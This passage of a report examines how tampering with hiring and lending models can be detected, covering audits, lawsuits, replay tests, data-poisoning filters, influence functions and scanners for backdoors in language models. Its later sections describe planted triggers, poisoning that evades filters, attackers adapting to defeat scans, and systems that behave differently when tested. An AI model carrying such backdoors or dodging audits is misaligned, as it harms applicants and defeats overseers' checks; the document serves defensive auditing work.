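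Someone who tampers with a model can also keep the bias moderate. If an AI favors one group in 74 percent of shortlists instead of 50 percent, a recruiter would have to tally about 30 shortlists to have a good chance of noticing. Each participant in the résumé study saw only two biased shortlists.

Recruiters are better at spotting bias when they are given fairness figures. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed a dashboard of these figures to 35 human resources staff and 35 job seekers. Most correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, and those who spent longer on the task did better. But even after using the dashboard, the typical participant scored only 43 percent on a test of how the figures worked. The researchers also asked participants to look for a disadvantaged group, and the data were invented, with biases that the dashboard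 could display.

### Applicants nobody reads

All these reviewers saw the people the model had marked down, but in practice reviewers often don't. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes a hiring vendor whose models label each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend" before the employer decides. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without human review. Companies that do use human reviewers may still tell them to start at the top of the list and stop when they have enough candidates.

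Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and a recruiter reads the top 100 résumés. Someone alters the model so that ten strong applicants fall from the top 100 to around 300th place. Ten slightly weaker applicants replace them, and the recruiter sees only good résumés and notices nothing odd. If the model had instead moved up ten clearly unqualified applicants, the recruiter would have noticed quickly. Human review is therefore much better at catching applicants who were wrongly moved up than those who were wrongly rejected.

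The employer could have someone read a random sample of the rejected files without seeing their scores. A sample of 50 from the 900 would have about a 44 percent chance of including at least one of the ten. The reader would then have to recognize that the applicant belonged in the top 100 and treat one surprising rejection as more than an ordinary mistake.

### What a rejected applicant learns

Rejected applicants have the strongest motive to complain but usually know very little about the decision. US federal law generally lets employers reject people without giving a reason, and university rejection letters seldom include one.

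Lenders have to say more. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant its specific reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the act, describes one way to find those reasons when a model made the decision. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the cutoff, and reports the factors where the applicant fell furthest short.

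For example, suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 480 points.

| Factor | Average near the cutoff | Applicant, original model | Applicant, altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 190 | 205 | 205 |
| Existing debts | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| Time in current job | 118 | 118 | 90 |
| Total | 483 | 498 | 470 |

The applicant would get the loan under the original model. But somebody has cut the points for her length of employment by 28, so the lender refuses her and gives "length of employment" as the reason. The notice is accurate, because that factor did cause the refusal. She has been in her job for two years and may well believe that is too short. According to the commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, and the notice doesn't tell her that two years in a job earned more points last month or that it still does for somebody else.

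Notices are more useful against false inputs. If a clerk had added $9,000 to an applicant's recorded debts, she would see her debts mentioned in the notice, and she could get a free copy of her credit report and dispute the entry. But she would have little reason to question a figure that was a few cents too high, even if those cents triggered a backdoor.

A refusal by itself is also poor evidence of tampering. A person who suspects it can update that suspicion with Bayes' rule:

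odds after refusal = odds before × P(refusal | tampered) / P(refusal | honest).

If an honest model refuses 40 percent of an applicant's group and a tampered one refuses 50 percent, a refusal is 1.25 times as likely under tampering. An applicant who thought there was a 10 percent chance of tampering should raise that estimate to about 12 percent after a refusal. A university that admits 5.4 percent of applicants refuses nearly everyone anyway, so a refusal there would raise the estimate only to 10.3 percent, even if tampering halved the group's chance of admission. Repeated refusals add more evidence, but a weak application would explain them too. To tell which explanation is right, applicants would have to compare their results with those of similar people in other groups, whom they have no ordinary way to find.

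### The Workday case

A lawsuit against Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organizations use, suggests how long it takes to turn individual complaints into evidence. Derek Mobley first sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). The case's central claims are about discrimination and don't depend on anyone having sabotaged a model.

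In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, a federal judge also let claims under California law go ahead (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). On November 10, Workday asked the court to break up the group suing over age and to refuse the broader class action the plaintiffs want. Breaking up the group would leave its members to sue individually, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

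*Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes Workday's arguments, which point to problems that victims of tampering would also face. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000 people. Each employer decides whether to switch these features on and how to configure them, so applicants can't tell whether the software scored them. Workday also says that the data it handed over contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore didn't analyze age and declined to give an opinion on causation. Without ages, nobody can calculate how often the software marked down older applicants.

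The company adds that applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because people who got the job had little reason to join the case. A useful comparison would need the records of everyone who applied, which belong to the employers.

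The hearing will take place about four years after Mobley's first complaint. By then, a vendor that updates its software monthly, as Talenteria does, would have released more than 40 versions since the one in dispute.

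## What can be detected from the decisions alone?

An employer that records its applicants' race, sex and age alongside the model's decisions can calculate each group's selection rate without seeing inside the model. A regulator or outside researcher can do the same if given the records. Nobody has yet done this calculation in the Workday case.

### Four million applications

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues analyzed 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people sent to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used models from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. The vendor trained each model to distinguish how at least 50 of an employer's current staff played from how random people in its database played. The model then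 labeled each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend." The average position drew about 2,400 applications, so few employers could have read the ones labeled "do not recommend."

The decisions passed the four-fifths rule across all positions combined. The models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The researchers then applied the rule to each position separately, as US guidelines do. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

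| | Asian applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, all applications pooled | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 82 of 772 (10.6%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.74% | 25.87% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 18.5% | 30.7% |
| Extra recommendations at the most favored group's rate | 29,320 | 11,513 |

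Sorting the positions by occupation was not enough to reveal the problem, because architecture and engineering was the only named occupational group with an overall ratio below 0.8.

Stanford HAI uses an example about warehouse and finance jobs to show how a total can hide such gaps. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply for each kind of job. For the finance jobs, a model recommends 350 people from group A and 250 from group B, and for the warehouse jobs it does the reverse. Each group gets 600 recommendations for 1,000 applications, so the pooled ratio is 1, although the ratio for each kind of job is 0.71. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) quotes Bana as saying this is "roughly the pattern we found." But only 4 of 877 positions had adverse impact on white applicants, so there were few large biases in the opposite direction. More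 probably, the many positions with small gaps diluted the ones with large gaps.

The study found disparity but did not find tampering. The researchers don't yet know why the tools are biased, according to Stanford University (2026). Pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model it builds, and an employer influences its model mainly by choosing which employees serve as examples. If an employer chose them to keep a group out, the figures could look just like those of an employer whose best staff happened to come from one group.

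When one vendor serves every employer, rejection by all of them is weak evidence of the blacklisting that many rejected applicants suspect. In these data, 10 percent of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none. If the decisions had been independent, with the overall rejection rate of 41.8 percent, the figure would have been about 3 percent. The excess can be explained without a blacklist, because the vendor reused each person's game results for up to 330 days and some employers shared a model.

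### Small samples and false alarms

Breaking the data down by position leaves fewer people in each comparison. Bommasani and colleagues tested a position only if at least 30 of its applicants had reported their race. With 15 people in each of two groups and about half recommended, the gap in recommendation rates must reach 36 percentage points to be statistically significant. At a position of average size with the study's overall racial mix, about 86 applicants would have identified as Black and 342 as white, and a gap of 12 points would be enough. The test for Black applicants covered only 772 of the 1,746 positions, so it would probably have missed tampering with the model for a rarely advertised job.

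The opposite problem, as in the earlier example of the 350 subgroups, is false alarms. If 772 positions were all perfectly fair, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would still flag about 39 of them. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the results from strongest to weakest and looks for the longest list of k positions on which even the weakest result satisfies

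p ≤ 0.05 × k / 772,

where p is the probability of a gap at least that large by chance. The strongest result on its own would need a p of about 0.00006, instead of 0.05. On average, at most 5 percent of the findings that survive this correction are false alarms.

The correction cut the number of positions flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82, and on Hispanic applicants from 46 to 6. Some of the positions no longer flagged may still have been unfair. The researchers note that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much for enforcement, since an agency can choose which employers to investigate.

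If an auditor can wait, a simpler remedy is to test the flagged positions again on new applicants. Of 39 fair positions falsely flagged in the spring, only about two would be flagged again in the fall. A bias that stayed in place would keep appearing, whether it was deliberate or accidental.

### New York's bias audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested the tool's outcomes within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. It must also notify candidates ten business days in advance, according to *Pramana* (2026). Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

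The audit calculates the selection rates and impact ratios by sex and race described earlier. It could expose a crude change that lowered the scores of all women or all Black applicants. But Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge the data from all positions and even all employers. The vendor in their study would have passed under that method.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that the audit's test for scores, which compares the share of each group scoring above the median, can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 50 from each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers and they are all from group A, nobody from group B gets an interview. Someone could produce this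 result just by rearranging scores within the top half.

Somebody could also alter the model a week after the audit, when the next one may be 51 weeks away. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reports that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process, or how the auditor gets access to the tool. When Galdon Clavell and González Sendino wrote software to automate the audits, they found that the reliability of the auditor's data was also a problem (*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, 2025).

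Many employers may never have commissioned an audit under New York City's Local Law 144. Only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), perhaps partly because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective," as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). For now, the law poses little risk to someone who tampers with a hiring tool in New York.

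### Replaying old applications

Outcome statistics compare different people, so they can't separate a change in the model from a change in who applies. An auditor can avoid this problem by giving the model the same applications repeatedly. The hiring study showed that this is practical with real systems. Bommasani and colleagues picked 1,000 past applicants at random and had pymetrics score them with 495 of its models. The scoring worked for 939 applicants and failed for the rest because the company had changed its infrastructure over the years.

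To use replay as an alarm, someone outside the development team collects a few thousand realistic applications and keeps them secret. On the day the firm approves a model, this person runs the applications through it and stores the scores. They repeat the run after every update and at random times in between. If the model is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same record the same score, any change in the scores between one approved update and the next shows that somebody has changed something.

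How many applications the set needs depends on how many inputs the change affects. If a change alters the decision for a share p of inputs, then s randomly chosen probes include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ˢ.

| Share of inputs affected | Chance that 1,000 probes find it | Probes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | more than 99.9% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 63% | about 3,000 |
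| 0.01% | 10% | about 30,000 |
| One person in 10 million | 0.01% | about 30 million |

The last row represents a direct edit aimed at one applicant, which random probes will almost never hit. But the edit can also shift the scores of unrelated applicants, as it did with applicant D in the two-tree example. An auditor can detect these side effects by comparing exact scores for a secret set of unrelated applicants, although the proof by Tyukin and colleagues makes this less promising for neural networks.

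Carefully chosen probes detect tampering better than probes picked at random. In *TamperNN*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) altered image classifiers in several ways, including retraining, compression and planting a backdoor, and counted how many probe images then got a different answer. Most kinds of alteration changed the answer for fewer than 2 percent of ordinary test images, and some went undetected with 100 such images. Images nudged close to the boundary between two classes were much more sensitive, and in the best case 86 percent of them got a different answer. The backdoor changed the answer for about 5 percent of ordinary images, compared with 45 percent of images made of random black and white pixels. By the formula above, ten probes would catch this backdoor about 42 percent of the time with ordinary images and 99.8 percent of the time with random-pixel images.

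For a lender, the equivalent of a boundary image is an application that scores just above or below the cutoff. However, neither the ordinary images nor the specially selected ones revealed one alteration in the study, which lowered accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. The formula also assumes that probes detect alterations independently, which is optimistic if the sealed applications resemble each other.

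An approved update is harder to judge because it should change some scores. Suppose the sealed set includes 1,000 applications from women, and an update turns 60 approvals into refusals and 30 refusals into approvals. The women's selection rate falls by 3 percentage points. An auditor comparing different applicants would need thousands from each group to notice a gap that small, as in the earlier sample-size example. With the sealed set, the auditor can compare decisions on the same applications, and 90 reversals would split this unevenly by chance less than one time in 400. The developer then has to explain the shift, which may be innocent, since newer loan files can justify a stricter model.

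### Is it still the same language model?

Replay is harder with a language model, which can answer the same question differently each time. Some of this variation is intentional, because the software picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities. The probabilities also change slightly, because the provider processes many customers' requests together on varying hardware (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). Either effect could have contributed to the varying scores that Privacy International got for identical CVs. An auditor therefore has to check whether the answers have changed by more than this ordinary variation.

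The question matters because many firms rent their models from providers who can change them without notice. *Did the Model Change?* (2021) examined 36 cases among commercial prediction services and found significant changes in 12.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of answers to the same prompts, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the provider. For each pair of answers, they count the positions at which the text is identical, and they calculate

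distance = (average match within the trusted answers) + (average match within the provider's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two).

If both collections come from the same model, answers match about as well between collections as within them, and the distance is close to zero. To judge whether an observed distance is suspicious, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the collections and count how often chance alone produces a distance at least as large.

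Chauvin and colleagues reduced the cost by asking for a single word and reading the probabilities that some providers return with it. In a follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues did not need the probabilities. They search for prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the parameters makes the model start with the same word every time. Five such prompts, sent three times each, are enough for a check.

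The table compares the three methods. The AUC here is the chance that a changed model looks more suspicious than an unchanged one. An endpoint is one provider's version of one model.

| Method | Result in controlled tests | Result on commercial services |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Typically noticed 77.4% of changes, with 5% false alarms | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the published model |
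| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | AUC of 0.915 | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints in over four months |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | AUC of 0.90 | 8 of 53 endpoints changed in 23 days |

The newest method still detected a single step of retraining fairly well, with an AUC of 0.87. Retraining a language model on one subject also tends to affect its answers on others. Gao and colleagues retrained a model on computer code and detected the change from how it continued Wikipedia articles. Poisoned retraining of a résumé screener might therefore show up in its answers to prompts unrelated to hiring, whereas editing a few leaves of a decision tree affects only the applicants sorted into those leaves. But all the methods tested in the 2025 study did poorly on LoRA, a popular kind of retraining that needs less computing power and changes the parameters much less.

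False alarms add up when a test runs often. An hourly test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would raise more than one false alarm a day. To get fewer than one a year, the rate would have to be about 1 in 9,000. In their hourly monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They still could not confirm most of the 37 changes. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, and two didn't reply. In the 2026 study, one provider's public change log confirmed that the provider had replaced a model with an entirely different one.

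A provider can also have honest reasons for running the same model with different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that allows for this by comparing the provider with a range of legitimate configurations. The test kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 honest endpoints, and needed only a few hundred requests to detect a provider that answered 10 percent of them with another model. None of these tests can distinguish sabotage from a cost-saving measure, so an alarm is only a reason to investigate.

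### Matched pairs

Replay reveals only that a model has changed. To test whether it treats people differently because of their sex or race, an auditor can submit two applications that differ only in that trait. Researchers have long used this method on human employers. In the largest such study in the United States, which Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed, they sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies and concluded that applicants with distinctively Black names faced discrimination in 7 percent of the positions.

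If the model is deterministic, one pair can be enough. When the score changes and nothing but the applicant's sex has changed, sex caused the difference. If the model is noisy, the auditor has to submit each version several times. Suppose identical copies of a résumé get scores that vary with a standard deviation of σ = 0.8 on a ten-point scale, and a man's version scores 7.1 and a woman's 6.4. With m submissions of each version, the standard error of the gap is

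σ × √(2/m).

With one submission each, the standard error of the gap is 1.13 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 0.7 points. With 25 each, the standard error falls to 0.23 points, and chance would produce an average gap of at least 0.7 points in either direction only about one time in 500.

This would show that the model treats these two versions differently, but the cause might be a quirk of one name or one résumé. To show a bias against women in general, the auditor needs many different pairs. Let J be the number of pairs and τ the standard deviation of the trait's effect from one résumé to another. The standard error of the average gap is then

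√(τ²/J + 2σ²/(Jm)).

With τ = 1 and a budget of 500 submissions, submitting 10 pairs 25 times each gives a standard error of 0.32 points, while submitting 250 pairs once each gives 0.10. An investigation of bias against a group should therefore use many different pairs, though resubmitting the same pair is the right method for investigating one person's complaint.

Matched pairs can miss discrimination that works through facts other than the protected trait. If somebody has altered a lending model to penalize a district where most residents belong to a minority, changing an applicant's recorded race but not the address won't change the decision. The pymetrics models scored people on how they played games, with no name or photograph to swap, yet still had adverse impact in many positions. Matched pairs therefore complement outcome statistics, which can detect such indirect effects but can't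 isolate their cause.

### Sampling live decisions

A system may behave differently when it detects a test, a risk that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) raises about dishonest providers of language models. Auditors can make test queries look exactly like ordinary traffic, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends. Checking decisions that the system has already made about real people is more reliable. If the auditor picks them at random afterward, nobody could have known at the time which ones would be checked.

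To let an auditor check for changes to the inputs or the model, the firm has to save every application as the applicant sent it, the record as the model received it, and the score the model returned. It also needs a sealed copy of the approved model, and the people who run the live system must not be able to alter that copy or the saved data. The auditor then checks a sample of applications. If an application differs from the record the model received, somebody or something changed the input, for example by adding a few cents to a debt. If the live score differs from the sealed copy's score for the same record, the live system wasn't running the approved model.

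If a lender makes 50,000 decisions a year and somebody has altered 60 of them, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 98 percent chance of including at least one altered decision. If only one decision was altered, the chance is 6 percent. But a lender with a small model can score all 50,000 records again in minutes, which will reveal even an edit aimed at one applicant as soon as that person applies. An auditor using random probes would have to guess who the target was. With a noisy language model, the auditor would have to score each record several times and could be confident only about large differences.

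Comparing the live system with the sealed copy can't detect tampering that happened before the firm approved the model. If the training data were already poisoned, or an operator chose the model because it rejected a personal enemy, the live system and the copy will make the same decisions.

A lender can still catch some of these cases by approving a small random share of applicants who score just below the cutoff and seeing who repays. If it lends to 150 such men and 150 such women, and 67 percent of the men and 81 percent of the women repay, the model has been applying a stricter standard to women. If both groups were equally likely to repay, a gap that large would occur less than one time in 100. The lender will lose money on some of these loans, and the test takes as long as the loans do. It works only for groups, because a single repaid loan doesn't prove that refusing it would have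 been wrong.

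## What can be detected with access to the data, code and model?

An auditor needs the training data, the code and the model's parameters to find out whether a model was already corrupt when the firm approved it. All three are necessary because a direct edit to the model leaves the data clean, and poisoned data can produce a model that matches its code exactly.

### Filtering the training records

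Outlier filters flag records that differ from the rest, such as one showing a 25-year-old with 30 years in one job. They catch careless forgeries. But they would miss the ten false records in the example of the 40 middle-income women, because those records describe women much like the real ones, and 16 of the real women also defaulted.

*CatBack* (2025), which plants backdoors in tables of data, tested two popular filters on a census file of 26,048 records, 520 of them poisoned. Isolation Forest flags records that a few random splits separate from all the others. DBSCAN groups similar records into dense clusters and flags the records left over.

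| Filter | Poisoned records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 0 of 520 | 520 of 25,528 (2%) |
| DBSCAN | 94 of 520 (18%) | 14,204 of 25,528 (56%) |

Flagging 520 records at random would have caught about ten poisoned ones. DBSCAN flagged clean records three times as often as poisoned ones, so by its criteria the forged records were less unusual than those of real people. It did somewhat better on a larger forest cover dataset, but about 97 percent of the records it flagged there were clean.

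A filter can do much better when it looks for one specific kind of forgery. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) studied models that are already trained and make each prediction by reading a table of past cases. Adding one copy of an applicant's record to that table with the wrong outcome reversed 53 percent of correct predictions in one model and 65 percent in another, on average across 30 public datasets. Three copies reversed almost all of them, while predictions for everyone else barely changed. A simple search for exact duplicates before each prediction found every false copy, and flagged only about 2 percent of cases when nobody had tampered. The search would miss a false record that only resembles the applicant's.

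Some tests have a mathematical limit on how much poisoned data they can miss. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) proves such a limit for its own test, which missed less in practice. Lenders that use tree-based models have had fewer specialized defenses. As of October 2024, *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024) reported no known training method designed specifically to protect groups of decision trees from poisoned data, although general-purpose methods also work on them.

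### Recording where the data came from

An auditor can sometimes identify false records by their source even when their content looks genuine. Suppose the lender's file lists the supplier of each record, and all ten false defaults came from one data vendor. About 40 percent of the real women in this category defaulted. If the vendor's records were genuine, the chance that all ten women defaulted would be 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. If the file didn't list suppliers, the auditor couldn't pick out the ten false records among the 26 defaults.

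The source matters even more for the models that Alparslan studied, because a firm may let them read a live table that its staff update every day. Someone could add a false row, wait for the decision and then delete the row, leaving the firm unable to reproduce or explain the decision. Alparslan recommends restricting who can write to the table and logging the rows behind each prediction, along with their source. The EU's AI Act already requires high-risk systems to have measures against attacks on training data and input data. Alparslan leaves it to lawyers to decide whether such a table is training data or input data.

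### Tracing a decision to its records

An applicant's complaint gives the auditor a narrower question: which training records led to this refusal? The direct way to answer it is to remove one record, retrain the model, see whether the decision changes, and repeat this for every record. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes too much computing. Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. The estimated change in the model's parameters if record i were missing is

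H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

The gradient ∇ℓᵢ measures how much the loss on record i changes when the parameters change slightly, and H measures how sharply the loss over all records rises as the parameters move away from their fitted values.

In the simplest case, the model has one parameter, the share of middle-income women who repaid. In the poisoned file, this is 24 of 50, or 48 percent. A default counts as 0, which is 0.48 below the share. Dividing that gap by the 50 records, the formula gives an estimated increase of 0.96 percentage points if one default is removed. The true increase is 0.98 points, since the share becomes 24 of 49.

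The estimate is less accurate when there are few records. If only five women were in the category and three had repaid, removing a default would raise the share from 60 to 75 percent, but the formula gives an increase of only 12 points. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects this by dividing each estimate by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is roughly the record's share of the data's total resistance to a change in the parameters. Here hᵢ is 1/5, so the corrected estimate is 12/0.8, or 15 points, which is right. In tests on images, emails and sound recordings, the ordinary formula typically underestimated the effect of removing records, and the corrected one came much closer. The same happened in a test with a mislabeled picture planted in the training data. An auditor who relied on the ordinary formula might therefore dismiss a planted record as harmless.

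Neither formula distinguishes false records from true ones. In the lending example, the 16 genuine defaults get the same influence score as the ten false ones. But the auditor has to check only 26 files, instead of 1,000, against the lender's payment records.

Influence functions are often too slow for neural networks. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) tested four versions on a small set of student records, and they took between just under an hour and 70 hours per person. The paper's own method looks for a few recorded outcomes in the training data that would change a person's result if they were reversed. It ranks training records by how much each would affect a simple linear model's prediction for that person, and by how similarly the network processes the training record and the person's own record. It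 then reverses the top-ranked outcomes, retrains the network and checks whether the person's result changes.

In the German credit file, an exhaustive search showed that reversing a single recorded outcome could change the prediction for 38 of 182 people. The new method found all 38, while picking records at random found 17. On four larger files, where the method could reverse up to 0.1 percent of outcomes, it changed the predictions for 9 to 22 percent of people. It took an average of between 15 seconds and just over three minutes per person, depending on the file. Many honest decisions therefore also depend on a handful of records. Finding such a record gives the auditor something to verify, but it isn't evidence that anyone forged it.

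An attacker may also try to mislead this kind of search. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) warns that researchers have rarely considered participants who manipulate influence scores while keeping the model useful.

### Guarantees against a few false records

A certificate proves that no change to k or fewer training records could have altered a decision, so it can protect the decision even if nobody finds the false records. One method, developed by Levine and Feizi, splits the training file into separate parts, trains one model on each and has the models vote. Suppose 101 models vote 70 to 31 to approve a loan. Each false record can corrupt only the model trained on its part of the file, and reversing the vote would require corrupting 20 models, so the approval is safe against any 19 false records. The drawback is that each model learns from less than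 1 percent of the data. With 1,000 loan files, each model would get about ten, which is far too few.

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, study how many recorded outcomes would have to change before a single linear model could give one person a different answer. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method can solve it quickly for every large file. Instead, they calculate a lower and an upper limit. For the lower limit, they divide the file into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. For the upper limit, they add many copies of the person's record with the opposite outcome, train a model on the enlarged file and count how many of the original records it gets wrong.

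| Data | Training records | Average lower limit | Average upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 |
| Census | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 |

In the census file, the lower limit was zero for about 85 percent of people, so for them it guarantees nothing.

Even a high lower limit is easy to misread. The definition counts how many outcomes must change before some linear model gives the new answer and fits every training record perfectly, which real models don't do. A model that refuses the 40 middle-income women is wrong about the 24 who repaid, so the definition requires at least 24 changes. But changing five outcomes was enough to make the lender's model refuse all 40. The method is more useful for contesting a decision, as its developers also suggest. A refused applicant could check the outcomes it picks out and object if any are wrong.

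Other certificates depend on how the lender trains its model. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives exact answers for one training run with fixed starting parameters and record order. The guarantee may not hold if the lender retrains with a different seed. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose and Lessard (2025) point out that most certificates assume an attacker who changes the data once, before training. They offer guarantees against attackers who watch the model and adjust their false records as it learns. A lender that regularly retrains its model on new loans could face this stronger kind of attacker.

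### Rebuilding and signing the model

The auditor can look for direct edits by retraining the model with the lender's code and data, then comparing the resulting parameters with those of the finished model. This requires the same software versions, random seeds and order of records. With a tree-based model, the rebuilt copy can be identical. In the two-tree example, the edit that favored applicant A would then show up as four leaf values that differ from those in the rebuilt copy. Neural networks are harder to rebuild exactly, because the chips that train them may round numbers slightly differently each time. The auditor then has to decide how large a difference rounding could cause.

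Rebuilding the model doesn't reveal poisoned data, a self-serving choice of model or sabotage in the training code, because it reproduces all three. Somebody has to read the code to find the sabotage. Language models aren't yet dependable for this. Chou and colleagues cite three studies in which the models frequently missed sabotage.

Once the auditor accepts a model, the firm can use a digital signature to make later changes detectable. The firm calculates a fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anybody alters even one digit, and someone outside the development team signs the fingerprint and the date. Anyone with access to the live file can then check whether it matches the signed version, but this check can't reveal tampering that happened before the signing. Chou and colleagues recommend that firms keep dated versions, so that a court or regulator can judge a contested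 decision using the model that made it. Otherwise a firm could defend an old refusal with a new model chosen for the purpose.

### Scanning language models for hidden behavior

An employer that downloads a language model to screen résumés usually can't rebuild it, because few makers publish all their training data and the computing would cost too much. So researchers have developed ways to scan finished models for backdoors. One approach is to search for a trigger directly. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a test in which a scanner looked for a ten-token phrase that would make a model produce a fixed 20-token output. The scanner rated a model as more suspicious if the phrase worked on a larger share of ordinary prompts.

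Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, relies on language models' tendency to memorize their training text. It lets the model generate text freely, collects fragments that keep recurring and tests which of them act like triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models that had a backdoor with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, and even a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean models would raise no false alarms on it about one time in 18.

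This approach also depends on the model outputting the memorized text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the free-generation step on a model whose trigger was a manner of speaking (an obsession with a fictional franchise) instead of a set phrase. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the trigger.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, examines a model's parameters without running the model. In two small language models, the method's top candidate for the trigger was part of the real one for all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker adapted to the scan, the method failed in all 16 cases.

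Other detectors check each input as it arrives. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) flags inputs whose results it can't trace to trusted data. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, it rated an input with a simple trigger as more suspicious than a normal one about 99 percent of the time. In a test with a more complex trigger, two older detectors did little better than chance, while the new one was nearly perfect.

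*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Its detector caught 99.3 percent of inputs containing a backdoor trigger, compared with 54.8 percent for the best earlier defense, and wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean inputs. After identifying the trigger, the researchers retrained the models to ignore it, which reduced its success rate from 95 to 1 percent.

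A false-alarm rate of 5 percent is high for an employer. If 5 of 10,000 résumés contained a trigger, the detector would probably flag all five, but also about 500 résumés without one. An employer that automatically rejected every flagged résumé would harm far more applicants than the backdoor did. A clean scan also can't rule out a backdoor of the undetectable kind.

### What each level of access reveals

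Chou and colleagues set out which kinds of access would expose a direct edit or a self-serving choice of model. Documents and sample outputs expose neither, because a firm can describe an edit as "post-processing" and a search as ordinary model selection. Adding black-box tests doesn't help, since the altered or chosen model answers every query consistently. Access to the training data and code exposes the direct edit but not the self-serving choice, since the chosen model matches its code. To catch that choice, the auditor also needs a search plan that the firm registered in advance, to check whether the plan leads to the model the firm is using. All this assumes that fear of penalties keeps the firm from lying outright in its documents.

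The researchers then compared these levels of access with 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, which they found with the help of a language model and reviewed by hand. None of the 54 requires a firm to register its search in advance. The table shows what some of the rules for hiring and lending let outsiders see.

| Rules | Always | On request or in some cases |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, Illinois and California hiring rules | Documents | – |
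| New York City's hiring law | Documents | Black-box tests |
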